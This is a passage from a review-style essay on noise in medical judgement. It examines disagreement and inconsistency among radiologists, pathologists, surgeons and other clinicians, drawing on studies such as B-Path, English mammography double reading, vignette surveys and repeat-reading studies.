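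Other reviews have gathered related evidence without looking specifically for disagreement. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020) narrowed 22,296 search results to 25 studies, most of them on diagnosis, and sorted the influences on doctors' reasoning into features of the patient, the physician and the surroundings. Only some of these influences produce noise. A doctor should reason differently about a patient with different symptoms, but the same patient should not receive a different diagnosis because the room is busy. Counting the studies that found an effect of context therefore doesn't show how many found noise.

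Dentistry shows how much a review's scope can affect what it finds. *Determinants of Clinical Decision Making under Uncertainty in Dentistry*, a scoping review from 2023, includes a study in which ten paediatric dentists varied widely in their decisions about treating tooth decay. Its main finding was that dentists should put more effort into calibration, training people to apply a scale or rule in the same way. Dlugos and colleagues would have excluded that study even with better search terms, because they accepted only studies of physicians and surgeons.

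None of these reviews gives a single figure for noise in medicine, and such a figure would probably mean little. Within disability assessment alone, Barth and colleagues found results ranging from 0.91, where raters distinguished between people very consistently, to a kappa of −0.10, where they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. An average across all specialties would combine differences at least that large, and it would change whenever a reviewer added more easy or difficult cases. A hospital that wants to know how noisy its doctors' judgements are will learn more from studies of the same kind of judgement in similar patients.

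## Many clinicians reading the same slides and scans

An X-ray film or microscope slide stays the same for every viewer, so researchers can show one case to dozens of clinicians and know that any differences come from how they read it. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the subject, describes how radiology became well known in the 1950s for studying its own errors. Radiologists at the time insisted that they were no worse than other doctors and were only easier to test.

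In these studies, readers usually work alone and see the same images. Most studies also compare the readings with a reference diagnosis, which is itself the judgement of one or more readers.

### An early test with chest X-rays

*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes a study for the US Veterans Administration, which wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray was best for tuberculosis screening. Investigators X-rayed everyone in one of its institutions in all four ways, and five experts read each set of films independently. The experts had met beforehand to agree on their terms. Even so, on the large celluloid films that hospitals treated as the standard, one reader called 50 of the 1,256 films positive, another called 100, and the other three fell in between. These differences in how often the readers called films positive overall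 are level noise.

To judge the three cheaper kinds of film, the investigators needed to know which people had signs of tuberculosis. If they treated one expert's readings of the standard films as correct, the cheaper films seemed to miss between 24% and 30% of the positive cases. But when the same expert read the standard films twice, his first reading missed 22% of the cases he called positive on the second. His own inconsistency therefore explained much of the cheaper films' apparent weakness.

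Yerushalmy therefore replaced the single expert with a majority vote, counting a person as positive if at least three of the five readers judged the standard film positive. This gave 61 positives. Under the same rule, the readers missed only 10% of them on each of the cheaper films.

Later work by the radiologist Henry Garland caused alarm. Lysen reports that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. The first figure is easy to misinterpret, because Garland found that experienced radiologists missed disease in about 30% of the films that showed it but wrongly flagged only 2% of the clear ones. In the Veterans Administration's survey, about one film in twenty showed disease. With so many clear films, a radiologist with those error rates would be wrong about three or four films in every hundred.

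### 115 pathologists and 240 breast biopsies

The best-known modern study of this kind is B-Path (Breast Pathology), which Elmore and her colleagues (2015) published in *JAMA*. They wanted to know how often ordinary US pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, would agree with an expert panel about a breast biopsy.

The team drew 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont and split them into four sets of 60. The 115 pathologists who finished the study came from eight states, and each read one set, so about 29 people read every slide. They knew the woman's age and the type of biopsy, and they could take as long as they liked. Altogether they gave 6,900 diagnoses, which the researchers sorted into four categories:

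- **Benign without atypia:** harmless tissue.
- **Atypia:** an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it.
- **Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS):** abnormal cells that fill the milk ducts but have not broken out of them.
- **Invasive cancer:** cancer that has spread into the surrounding tissue.

Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses. They first read all 240 slides separately, then resolved their disagreements in four full-day meetings. Before those meetings, they were unanimous on only 75% of the slides.

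| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious | Panel members' own first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| All slides | 75% | 10% | 15% | 90% |

The last column overstates the panel's accuracy, because the panel members helped to set the diagnoses used as the correct answers. Even so, one in five of their first readings of the atypia slides differed from the diagnosis they later agreed on.

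These percentages measure accuracy rather than noise, and the 48% could also have arisen if all the pathologists shared a stricter idea of atypia. On 17 slides, the panel had been divided at first and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. When the researchers counted the participants' most common diagnosis as correct on those slides, the results hardly changed. This suggests that most of the errors were noise, with pathologists departing from their colleagues' usual diagnosis, and that only a few came from the whole group departing from the panel. The disagreement was also spread across many pathologists and slides, so removing a few poor readers would not have eliminated it.

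Pathologists' agreement with the panel rose from 72% among those who read fewer than five breast cases a week to 80% among those who read 20 or more. It was 78% in practices with at least ten pathologists and 74% in smaller ones. Pathologists with a main post at an academic medical centre reached 81%, against 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Each of these differences persisted after the researchers allowed for the other two, but they are small.

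*Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (2026) compared readings of 60 lung-cancer screening scans on Lung-RADS, a scale whose categories guide what happens to the patient next. Readings from a specialist referral hospital agreed closely with those of a chest radiologist (kappa 0.82), but readings from non-specialist hospitals agreed with hers or his much less (0.28). A patient's category therefore has a fair chance of changing if the scan is read at the other type of hospital.

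The breast pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They agreed with the panel on 63% of the readings for which they wanted a second opinion, and on 82% of the rest. But they didn't want a second opinion on most readings, so those readings still accounted for nearly half of all disagreements with the panel.

### Why borderline categories do worst

The appearance of breast tissue changes by degrees from normal to malignant, and pathologists impose the boundaries that divide it into four categories. Almost everyone will give the same diagnosis for a slide in the middle of a category, but a very small difference of opinion can change the diagnosis of a slide near a boundary. Atypia is a narrow category with a boundary on each side, so a large share of its slides lie close to a boundary. The benign and invasive categories are at the ends of the range, so each has only one boundary.

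Lung-cancer pathology makes the effect easier to see because the judgement there is a number. Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1, and doctors use the result to decide who should have immunotherapy. The treatment options depend on whether the score is below 1%, from 1% to 49%, or 50% and above, so scores of 46% and 54% point to different treatments. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* (Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues, 2021) reports that when three lung pathologists scored 199 samples, their scores differed by an average of only 8 percentage points, yet all three put the sample in the same class only 62% of the time.

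Eye specialists explain disagreement about "plus disease" in a similar way. Plus disease is a swelling and twisting of the blood vessels in the retinas of premature babies, and it is one of the main signs that a baby needs treatment to prevent blindness. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, described the abnormality as a continuous spectrum and gave this as a basis for the variability in diagnosis. *SmartPlus* (2025), which presents a computer program for scoring the vessels, attributes the disagreement mainly to experts drawing the line in different places along that spectrum.

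If that is right, much of the disagreement is level noise, because an expert with a low cut-off will diagnose plus disease more often in any group of babies. Similarly, when nine breast pathologists from several countries graded more than 400 DCIS slides for *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2021), some tended to give lower grades than others.

In a later analysis of the B-Path data, reported in The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, Elmore's team called atypia and DCIS a "grey area" where there is not always a right or wrong diagnosis. Patients with these diagnoses are still usually treated. An editorial published with the analysis noted that a diagnosis of atypia leads to surgery to remove the tissue in almost all clinical settings. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (Ma, Semsarian and colleagues, 2023) reports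 that only 3% of American women diagnosed with DCIS have neither surgery nor radiotherapy.

The editorial suggested revising the categories. Merging two of them would raise agreement, because pathologists would no longer have to tell them apart, but it would help patients only if everyone in the merged category needed the same care. Ma and colleagues looked for evidence on this and found at most moderate agreement among pathologists in telling low-grade DCIS from other diagnoses. They also found several studies in which women with low-risk DCIS did about as well without surgery as with it. However, all of those studies looked back at old records, and the reviewers rated every one at high risk of bias. Women who skip surgery may differ from those who have it in ways the records don't show.

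### How the choice of cases sets the headline figure

The 75% agreement rate in B-Path depends heavily on which slides the researchers chose. They included many slides of atypia and DCIS to measure agreement on those diagnoses precisely. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 48% of readings of atypia slides and about 87% of readings of the other slides.

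In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), 13 experts from the UK and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies chosen because local groups of pathologists had failed to agree on them. Using disputed cases is a sensible way to find out what makes a slide hard, but the level of agreement can't be generalised to ordinary biopsies.

Elmore's team later corrected for the mix of cases by applying the test's error rates to the mix of diagnoses found among American women in their fifties who have a breast biopsy. Levitan (2016) reports in *Substantial Variation in Breast Biopsy Diagnoses for Atypia, DCIS Cases* that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses made from a single slide. It would consider 4.6% too serious and 3.2% not serious enough.

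The new mix also reverses the balance of errors. In the test set, pathologists underrated slides 15% of the time and overrated them 10% of the time. In the reweighted figures, overrating is more common, because most women who have a biopsy have benign tissue, which can be overrated but not underrated. A study's choice of cases can therefore affect its estimate of bias as much as its estimate of agreement.

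The 92.3% is an overall figure, and a woman's chance of having her diagnosis confirmed depends on what the diagnosis is. The panel would confirm about 97% of benign diagnoses and 98% of invasive cancers, but only about 70% of DCIS diagnoses. It would confirm only 38% of atypia diagnoses, and would call 53.6% of those slides benign and 8.6% DCIS.

The 53.6% and the 48% in the earlier table are shares of different groups of slides. Pathologists recognised atypia in 48% of the slides that the *panel* called atypia, so this figure measures how well they detect it. A woman who has just received a diagnosis of atypia needs the 53.6%, which is the share of slides called atypia by a *pathologist* that the panel would call benign.

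When benign slides far outnumber atypia, even a low error rate on them can produce more overcalls than correct diagnoses of atypia. Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that the panel would call 700 of 1,000 biopsies benign and 50 atypia. Pathologists recognise 48% of the atypia, which is 24 slides. Suppose they also mistake 4% of the benign slides for atypia, a lower rate than in the test, which adds 28 slides. Leaving the other categories aside, 28 of their 52 atypia diagnoses, or 54%, are overcalls. If the sample had instead contained 300 benign slides and 300 of atypia, the same error rates would have produced 144 correct diagnoses of atypia and 12 overcalls, so only 8% would have been wrong.

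### What a single slide leaves out

Reweighting changes only the mix of slides in the test. The pathologists had one slide per case, though in practice they usually look at several and can order further sections or special stains. They also had no colleague to consult, and no patient was waiting for the result. The ASCO Post notes that real diagnoses may be more accurate for some of these reasons. Researchers have since used the B-Path readings to simulate what second opinions would add.

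Other features of the test have the opposite effect. The panel picked the slide that best represented its diagnosis, so participants did not have to search several slides for the patch of tissue that mattered most, a step at which pathologists can also disagree. Participants who suspected that the test was full of difficult cases may also have looked harder for atypia than they would in routine work. It is hard to say whether noise is larger or smaller in everyday practice than in the test.

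Each pathologist read each slide only once, so the study can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. It also didn't follow the women, and Elmore and her colleagues acknowledge there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening in England avoids some of these problems because two people routinely read each mammogram. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) used records from 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014. The 192 readers were doing their normal work on a normal mix of women, deciding whether to recall each woman for more tests. The study includes only women whose second reader reported not knowing the first reader's decision, though a few second readers may have looked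 at it.

| | First screening | Later screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 86,287 | 315,395 |
| Both readers chose recall | 5,179 | 7,488 |
| Only one chose recall | 5,542 | 8,720 |
| Neither chose recall | 75,566 | 299,187 |
| Agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Agreement is very high, mainly because most women clearly do not need recalling. But among the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the readers agreed on 48% at first screenings and 46% at later ones.

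Quinn and colleagues argue that kappa is the wrong statistic for screening. They point out that it stayed at 0.62 even though later screenings are easier to read, because the reader can compare the new images with old ones. They prefer percentage agreement, which rose from 93.6% to 97.2%, and two related measures, which also rose. But percentage agreement, like kappa, depends on how often women are recalled, and first readers recalled only 3.9% of women at later screenings, against 9.6% at first ones. The readers' overlap on whom to recall did not improve, so the rise in percentage agreement is weak evidence that they had become more consistent.

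The study also shows that matching readers' overall recall rates would not be enough to eliminate noise. Percentage agreement was lowest when both readers had a high recall rate. The overall rates of two such readers differ little, so there is little level noise, but they seemed to be recalling different extra women, which is pattern noise.

The records include 6,856 women whose cancer was found at that screening, at the next one, or in between. The two readers disagreed about whether to recall 680 of them. In England a disagreement goes to arbitration, but in a programme with a single reader, whether such a woman had further tests would depend on who read her mammogram. Neither reader wanted to recall another 2,925 of the women. These decisions count as agreement in the table, and in some cases the readers may have been right, since a cancer found at the next screening may not have been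 visible at this one.

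## Surveys that give many clinicians the same written case

To study decisions about treatment and prognosis, researchers usually give clinicians a written case, or vignette, so that everyone gets the same age, symptoms and test results. Unlike a pathology slide, a real patient with a head injury can't be shown to a hundred clinicians in the same state, because the patient's condition changes by the hour and the first operation changes it further. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt, in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, present the method as a way to study situations that are rare, complicated or ethically difficult.

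A survey of written cases, like any noise audit, can measure how much clinicians disagree without knowing the right answer. This is useful because treatment decisions often have no right answer that anyone could check. Checking a prognosis against whether the patient lives or dies can also mislead, because the forecast can bring about the outcome. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient usually dies.

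### Whether to operate

Rutkow's 1982 survey of American surgeons covered five fields, including general surgery, gynaecology and eye surgery. Dlugos and colleagues report how far the surgeons agreed on whether an operation was needed in 19 test cases. The right-hand column below is derived from their figures, assuming the only possible answers were to operate or not.

| Surgeons giving the majority answer | Number of test cases | Chance that two surgeons picked at random would agree |
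|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 5 | Over 82% |
| 80–89% | 3 | 68–80% |
| 70–79% | 3 | 58–67% |
| 60–69% | 6 | 52–57% |
| 50–59% | 2 | 50–52% |

If 60% of surgeons would operate and 40% would not, two surgeons chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (both say yes 36% of the time and both say no 16%). In the eight cases with less than 70% agreement, a second surgeon would have confirmed the first one's opinion only a little more than half the time.

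The survey also included nine control cases, and on eight of them more than 95% of the surgeons agreed. The written format is therefore unlikely to have caused the disagreement, since the same surgeons could reach the same conclusion from a short description.

Rutkow also asked the surgeons about the same cases a second time. In 12 of the 19 test cases, surgeons reversed at least 20% of their answers. The share was 20–29% in eight cases, 30–39% in three and over 40% in one. If they had answered at random both times, they would have reversed about half their answers.

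Taking the middle of each band gives a rough estimate that, on an average test case, two different surgeons would have disagreed about 32% of the time, and one surgeon would have disagreed with his or her own earlier answer about 23% of the time. On these figures, this inconsistency within surgeons, or occasion noise, made up around 70% of the noise in the survey. It would still be about half with the values in the bands that make this share smallest. Most of the apparent disagreement between surgeons may therefore have arisen because individual surgeons had no settled opinion.

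The estimate is somewhat uncertain because Dlugos and colleagues don't give the number of surgeons or the time between the two rounds. Over a long interval, some surgeons might have changed their minds for good reasons, such as new research.

### Forecasts after a severe brain injury

Forecasts are useful for studying noise because clinicians can give them as numbers. Williamson, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 139 neurosurgeons at an international meeting for *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury* (2020). The neurosurgeons read about two patients who each had a blood clot pressing on the brain after a fall. One was 77, with pupils that reacted to light. The other was 60 and in a slightly deeper coma, with pupils that did not react.

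The neurosurgeons estimated each patient's chance of being alive after 30 days and of being able to communicate and manage everyday activities after six months. About half of the neurosurgeons, chosen at random, also received predictions from CRASH, a calculator based on the records of earlier patients. It gave both patients a 93% chance of being dead, in a vegetative state or severely disabled at six months. The table shows the median forecasts, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

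| Forecast | Without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 77-year-old alive at 30 days | 58% (30–80) | 40% (30–68) |
| 77-year-old functioning at six months | 30% (10–50) | 20% (10–40) |
| 60-year-old alive at 30 days | 40% (10–60) | 28% (15–50) |
| 60-year-old functioning at six months | 10% (1–50) | 6% (1–24) |

Without the calculator, a quarter of the neurosurgeons gave the older patient a chance of 10% or less of functioning at six months, and another quarter gave 50% or more. The patient's family might hear that recovery was very unlikely or that it was at least as likely as not, depending on which neurosurgeon was on call.

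The ranges are 10 to 26 percentage points narrower with the calculator in all four rows, but still wide. The paper's abstract suggests the opposite because it swaps the two groups' six-month figures for the older patient, and Dlugos and colleagues repeat the swapped figures in their review. Williamson and colleagues compared the groups' average forecasts but did not test whether the spread had changed by more than chance. Some of the narrowing may also have come from the lower forecasts, since answers close to zero have less room to vary. *Estimating prognosis for traumatic brain injury patients* (Elahi, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment, in which doctors who saw the calculator's score made forecasts closer to it.

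Neurosurgeons agreed less about how to treat the older patient when they had the calculator. Without it, 59 of 68 would have operated. With it, 49 of 70 would have, while 12 preferred medical treatment and nine preferred comfort care. The chance that two neurosurgeons picked at random would recommend the same thing fell from 76% to 54%. It seems that some decided surgery wasn't worthwhile because of the calculator, while most still thought it was. This could be an improvement if fewer such patients should have surgery, but the survey can't show whether they should.

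The neurosurgeons' predictions of recovery only partly explained whether they recommended surgery. Many recommended it even when they thought recovery very unlikely, so two who agreed about a patient's prospects could still disagree about whether to operate.

### When nobody knows the best treatment

Several surveys have covered brain aneurysms because doctors can treat them in different ways or leave them alone. In the Canadian survey by Roy and colleagues, neurosurgeons were divided over at least a third of the cases. Boisseau, Darsaut and colleagues (2022) later gave 60 cases to surgeons who reach the aneurysm by opening the skull and to doctors who treat it from inside the artery. Agreement was no better within each specialty than between the two, and it did not improve with experience. Of the 35 who answered a second time, 11 changed their recommendation in at least a fifth of the cases.

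Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020) explain the method behind such surveys in *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, using an earlier stroke study as their example. In that study, 86 French specialists read descriptions of 41 real patients and decided whether each should have a thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes a clot from the brain through a thin tube. Individual neurologists recommended it for between 30% and 90% of the patients, and individual specialists who carry out the procedure for between 37% and 98%, which is a great deal of level noise. In more than a third of the cases, at least a third of the doctors disagreed with the rest.

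About a third of the patients resembled those in successful trials of thrombectomy, a third probably did not need it, and the rest fell in between. Because of this mix, the result doesn't show how often doctors disagree about an ordinary series of stroke patients. Fahed and colleagues defend their choice of patients by comparing the survey to a test of a weighing scale, which should include a wide range of weights.

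They also argue that looking for the causes of such disagreement is usually misguided, because "no one knows which option is best". They see the disagreement as evidence of equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and think the right response is a randomised trial. This is a reasonable objection to treating all noise as a fault in the doctors. If every doctor had to follow the same rule before a trial had been done, they might all choose the worse treatment.

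A survey of cancer centres supports the idea that missing evidence causes much of the disagreement. Soff, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, received answers from 123 of the 314 certified colorectal cancer centres they contacted, most of them in Germany. One case described a 68-year-old whose colon cancer had grown through the outer surface of the bowel but had not reached the lymph nodes. After surgery, 39% of the centres would have given a combination of chemotherapy drugs, 28% a single type of drug and 33% no chemotherapy. Two centres picked at random would have agreed about a third of the time, roughly as often as if each had chosen among the three options by chance.

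The centres largely agreed on two control cases, for which the German guideline had strong evidence. The survey asked for the view of each centre's tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several fields, although one doctor could answer for the board. Discussion within each hospital had evidently not removed the differences between hospitals.

A guideline may not be enough to make clinicians agree if some of them doubt it. In *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, shoulder surgeons read identical cases of a common type of shoulder pain. Those who would not operate mainly cited the guidelines, while those who would operate stressed the benefits to patients. Surgeons chose surgery more often when the patient had a partly torn tendon. Some may have thought that the disappointing results of earlier trials did not apply to these patients, because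 the trials had excluded people with severe partial tears.

### Intensive care and life support

Level noise, the difference between doctors who ordered many interventions and those who ordered few, was modest in Elstein and colleagues' survey of critical care. According to Dlugos and colleagues, this difference did not depend on the prognosis the doctors received or on how much they expected the patient to benefit.

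Decisions to withdraw life support leave more room for doctors' own values. Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995) found that intensive-care staff consistently named certain features of the patient as important, but that their decisions showed "extreme variability". People can agree on which features matter and still weigh them very differently. Cook and colleagues thought that the staff's personal values might explain part of the variability.

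*Confidence in life-support decisions in the intensive care unit*, a companion paper, describes a survey of senior doctors, doctors in training and nurses at 37 Canadian hospitals. The respondents chose a level of care for each of 12 patients, on a scale from comfort measures only to full aggressive treatment.

In a real intensive-care unit, such differences might reflect what patients and their families want. In *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support*, Christakis and Asch (1995) gave doctors four written cases in which withdrawing support matched the patient's earlier statements and the family's current wishes. Doctors' willingness to withdraw it still varied with their own characteristics, including their religion. Some people would defend a doctor's right to refuse on grounds of conscience, but differences in patients' wishes can't explain this variation.

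### Changing the details of a case

A factorial survey can show which details of a case affect clinicians' answers. Researchers write many versions of one case, varying several details in different combinations, and compare the answers. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision* (Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 593 primary care doctors in Sweden. Each version described an appointment at which the doctor would normally use a practice that new guidelines advised against.

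The researchers varied six details. The patient was 25, 50 or 75 years old, and each of the other five details had two possible values, which makes 96 possible versions. They selected 24 that kept the details well balanced. Each doctor rated six of these, giving the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that they would provide the practice anyway. Requests appeared about equally often with cheap and expensive practices, for example, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a request separately from the effect of cost.

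| Detail of the case | Change in the stated likelihood, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The patient strongly requests the practice | +14 |
| The doctor has a positive view of it | +13 |
| It costs the clinic little | +11 |
| The evidence against it is convincing | −7 |
| It takes little of the doctor's time | +6 |
| The patient is 75 instead of 25 | +6 |

These changes are sizeable relative to the average likelihood of about 27%. A patient's request raised the likelihood by 29 points when the practice was quick, but made no difference when the practice was time-consuming. Researchers who varied only the request, and always described a time-consuming practice, would have concluded that doctors ignore patients' requests.

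These averages don't measure noise, because a request that moved every doctor by exactly 14 points would not change how much they disagreed. About 23% of the variance in the answers came from some doctors giving higher ratings than others on average. This level noise had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so seeing a doctor one standard deviation more willing than average made nearly as much difference as asking for the practice.

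An average effect can also hide pattern noise. If a request moves one doctor by 28 points and another not at all, the average effect is 14 points, but the two doctors will now respond differently to the same patient. The Swedish analysis did not estimate the effect of requests separately for each doctor, so it does not show whether the effect varied between doctors.

If each clinician judges many versions of a case, a researcher can estimate how much weight each one gives to each clinical feature and compare the weights. In *Factors influencing UK arthroplasty surgeons' decision‐making*, surgeons chose between replacing a patient's whole knee joint and replacing only its inner side. Five clinical features, each with two values, gave 32 versions of the case, and each surgeon rated 16 of them, which is enough to estimate these weights. Most factorial studies, which vary the features of a case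 in this way, have had other aims. Of the 21 experiments that Sheringham and colleagues reviewed, 17 examined whether the patient's ethnicity affected care, which is mainly a search for bias.

### Answers on paper and care in practice

One objection to all these surveys is that a decision on paper has no consequences. Doctors answering a survey do not have to face a frightened family or fill an operating list, so they may give the answer that sounds most correct rather than the one they would act on.

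*Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* turned the records of severe bleeds after childbirth into written cases and compared obstetricians' answers with the treatment in the records. The final treatment ranged from a drug to removal of the womb. The answers matched the records for 49 of 60 cases that the obstetricians had managed themselves (82%, kappa 0.75), but for only 29 of 60 that a colleague had managed (48%, kappa 0.30).

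The difference was largest for women whose doctors had used tamponade, inflating a balloon inside the womb to press on the bleeding. When obstetricians judged the written cases of 15 such women they had treated themselves, they chose the balloon for 14. For another 15 whom colleagues had treated, they chose it for only five and usually preferred to block the arteries that supply the womb.

The 82% suggests that obstetricians' answers on paper roughly match what they do on the ward, since both percentages should have been low if the two had little connection. The drop to 48% suggests that much of the disagreement in written surveys also exists in practice. But some obstetricians may have recognised their own cases and remembered what they did, which would make the paper answers seem closer to practice than they are.

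Other evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. Christakis and Asch found that doctors who were more willing to withdraw life support in the written cases also more often reported having done it, although both answers came from the same questionnaire. Sheringham and colleagues cite research in which written cases reflected clinicians' stated intentions and behaviour more closely than medical records did, possibly because busy doctors leave things out of the records. A mismatch between doctors' answers to written cases and the medical records can therefore result from incomplete records.

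The quality of the written cases also matters. Sheringham and colleagues rated only ten of the 21 experiments they assessed as good, and few had checked whether clinicians found the cases credible. If a case leaves out something important, doctors may fill the gap differently, and the survey will exaggerate the noise. Fahed and colleagues recommend giving only essential information, so that doctors have fewer details to interpret differently. But an emergency specialist who is used to asking for more may find such a case hard to judge.

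In other ways, a written case is likely to understate the noise, because it gives every doctor the same facts. In a clinic, one doctor may ask about a patient's family history and another may not.

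## The same clinician judging the same case twice

A single round of judgements can't separate occasion noise from settled differences between doctors. Suppose ten doctors at each of two hospitals read the same electrocardiogram, and at both hospitals nine doctors call it abnormal and one calls it normal. At the first hospital, the doctor who disagrees has a stricter standard and would call the tracing normal every time. At the second, all ten doctors have the same standard, but each would call this tracing normal one time in ten.

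The two hospitals would differ in a second round. At the hospital with the strict doctor, everyone would repeat their earlier answer, so none of the disagreement is occasion noise. At the other hospital, each doctor has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of saying "abnormal" both times and a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of saying "normal" both times. A doctor who calls a given case abnormal 90% of the time therefore agrees with their own earlier answer only 82% of the time, because they could give the less likely answer in either round.

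| Chance of answering "yes" on each occasion | Chance of giving the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 98% |

This calculation assumes that the first answer does not influence the second. Doctors who remember a case may repeat what they said before, and the study will then underestimate occasion noise. Researchers therefore usually wait several months before repeating a case, and some also mix the old cases with new ones.

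### Pathologists rereading their own slides

The B-Path study compared US pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies with an expert panel's. In its second phase, 49 of the pathologists each reread the same 60 slides at least nine months after their first readings, which gave 2,940 pairs of diagnoses. The table shows how often a pathologist's two diagnoses of the same slide agreed, and how often different pathologists agreed in the first round.

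| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists, first readings |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with one another. If their standards did not change between the rounds, dividing the rate at which they disagreed with themselves by the rate at which they disagreed with one another gives a rough estimate of the share of noise that is occasion noise. For atypia, the rates were 47% and 57%, so the share is about four fifths. For the other diagnoses it is between 70% and 76%, although rounding alone could move some of these figures by several points. Rutkow's repeat survey of surgeons gives a similar estimate of around 70%.

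If these shares are right, retraining the pathologists with unusual standards would remove only a small part of the disagreement. For a woman diagnosed with atypia, a second reading by the same pathologist months later would be almost as likely to change the diagnosis as a reading by another pathologist.

In one small study, stable differences between doctors seem to have mattered more than occasion noise. *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* describes how eight hospital doctors decided whether 40 written cases suggested heart failure, with five of the cases repeated. The three consultants had a kappa of 0.53 with their own earlier answers but only 0.25 with one another. For the three middle-grade doctors, the figures were 0.73 and 0.16. The two junior doctors repeated all their answers exactly, yet their kappa with each other was 0.47. However, with only five repeated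 cases, one changed answer can alter a kappa substantially.

### Which cases make experts change their minds

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed two earlier studies to examine whether the cases that experts disagree about are also the ones on which individual experts change their minds. In one study, 102 radiologists looked at mammograms and decided whether to recall the women for more tests. Between three and nine months later, they judged a second set that, without their knowledge, included 46 or 58 of the same mammograms. The typical radiologist changed about 21% of the repeated decisions.

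In the other study, 13 radiologists and chiropractors looked for serious abnormalities in 300 X-rays of the lower spine, and did so again three months later. They typically changed their answer on 13% of the X-rays.

Neither figure cleanly measures occasion noise in everyday work. All the repeated mammograms came from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years, so the 21% doesn't show how often radiologists change their minds about a cancer. The spine readers improved between sessions, with median accuracy rising from 86% to 91%. If a typical reader changed 13 answers in every 100 and ended up with five more correct, about nine changes were from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Purely random changes would be unlikely to improve accuracy that much.

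Litvinova and colleagues used a simple model of judgement to explain why the same cases cause both kinds of disagreement. In this model, experts take in a small sample of the available clues each time they look at a case and go with the majority. Suppose a reader notices three clues each time he or she looks at a film where 60% of the clues suggest disease. The chance that at least two of the three suggest disease is 65%, so the reader's answers on two occasions will differ about 46% of the time. On a film where 90% of the clues suggest disease, that chance is 97%, and the two answers will differ only about 5% of the time.

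In this model, a colleague who reads the film also samples its clues, so films on which experts often change their minds should also divide a group of readers. The data fitted this prediction, most clearly for the mammograms. Experts were also less confident about the cases that divided their colleagues, although they didn't know how the others had answered. The number of changes varied much more from case to case than from expert to expert, so a few careless readers can't have been the main cause of the changes.

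A doctor's consistency therefore predicts what colleagues would say better than it predicts whether the diagnosis is right. On mammograms that most radiologists got wrong, the more colleagues shared a radiologist's mistake, the more likely that radiologist was to repeat it. When an expert gave two conflicting diagnoses of the same case, choosing the more confident one was still more accurate than choosing at random.

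### Two identical videos

That model leaves out tiredness, distraction and new information, all of which could add to the inconsistency. A 2007 Danish study by Bytzer appears to show an extreme case. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reports that 127 endoscopists, who examine the gut with a camera on a flexible tube, diagnosed five video cases of patients with reflux or pain in the upper abdomen. Two of the videos were identical, but only 23% of the endoscopists gave both the same diagnosis.

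This 23% is not comparable with the pathologists' 53%. Saposnik and colleagues attribute the result to the information the endoscopists received beforehand, but do not specify how it differed between the two showings. If the endoscopists read a different history before each showing, they were judging two different cases with the same pictures, and the change in diagnosis would be an effect of context. Some of that change might be reasonable, since a patient's symptoms can help a doctor interpret an ambiguous patch of tissue.

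Agreement of 23% is also very low for random inconsistency. Someone who picks blindly between two diagnoses will repeat the first choice half the time, or a quarter of the time with four diagnoses. Having a favourite raises these rates. Apart from luck in the sample, occasion noise alone could reduce agreement to 23% only if there were at least five possible diagnoses and the endoscopists had almost no preference among them. More likely, the information pushed many of them from one diagnosis towards another. Two endoscopists who had received the same history might still have agreed with each other.

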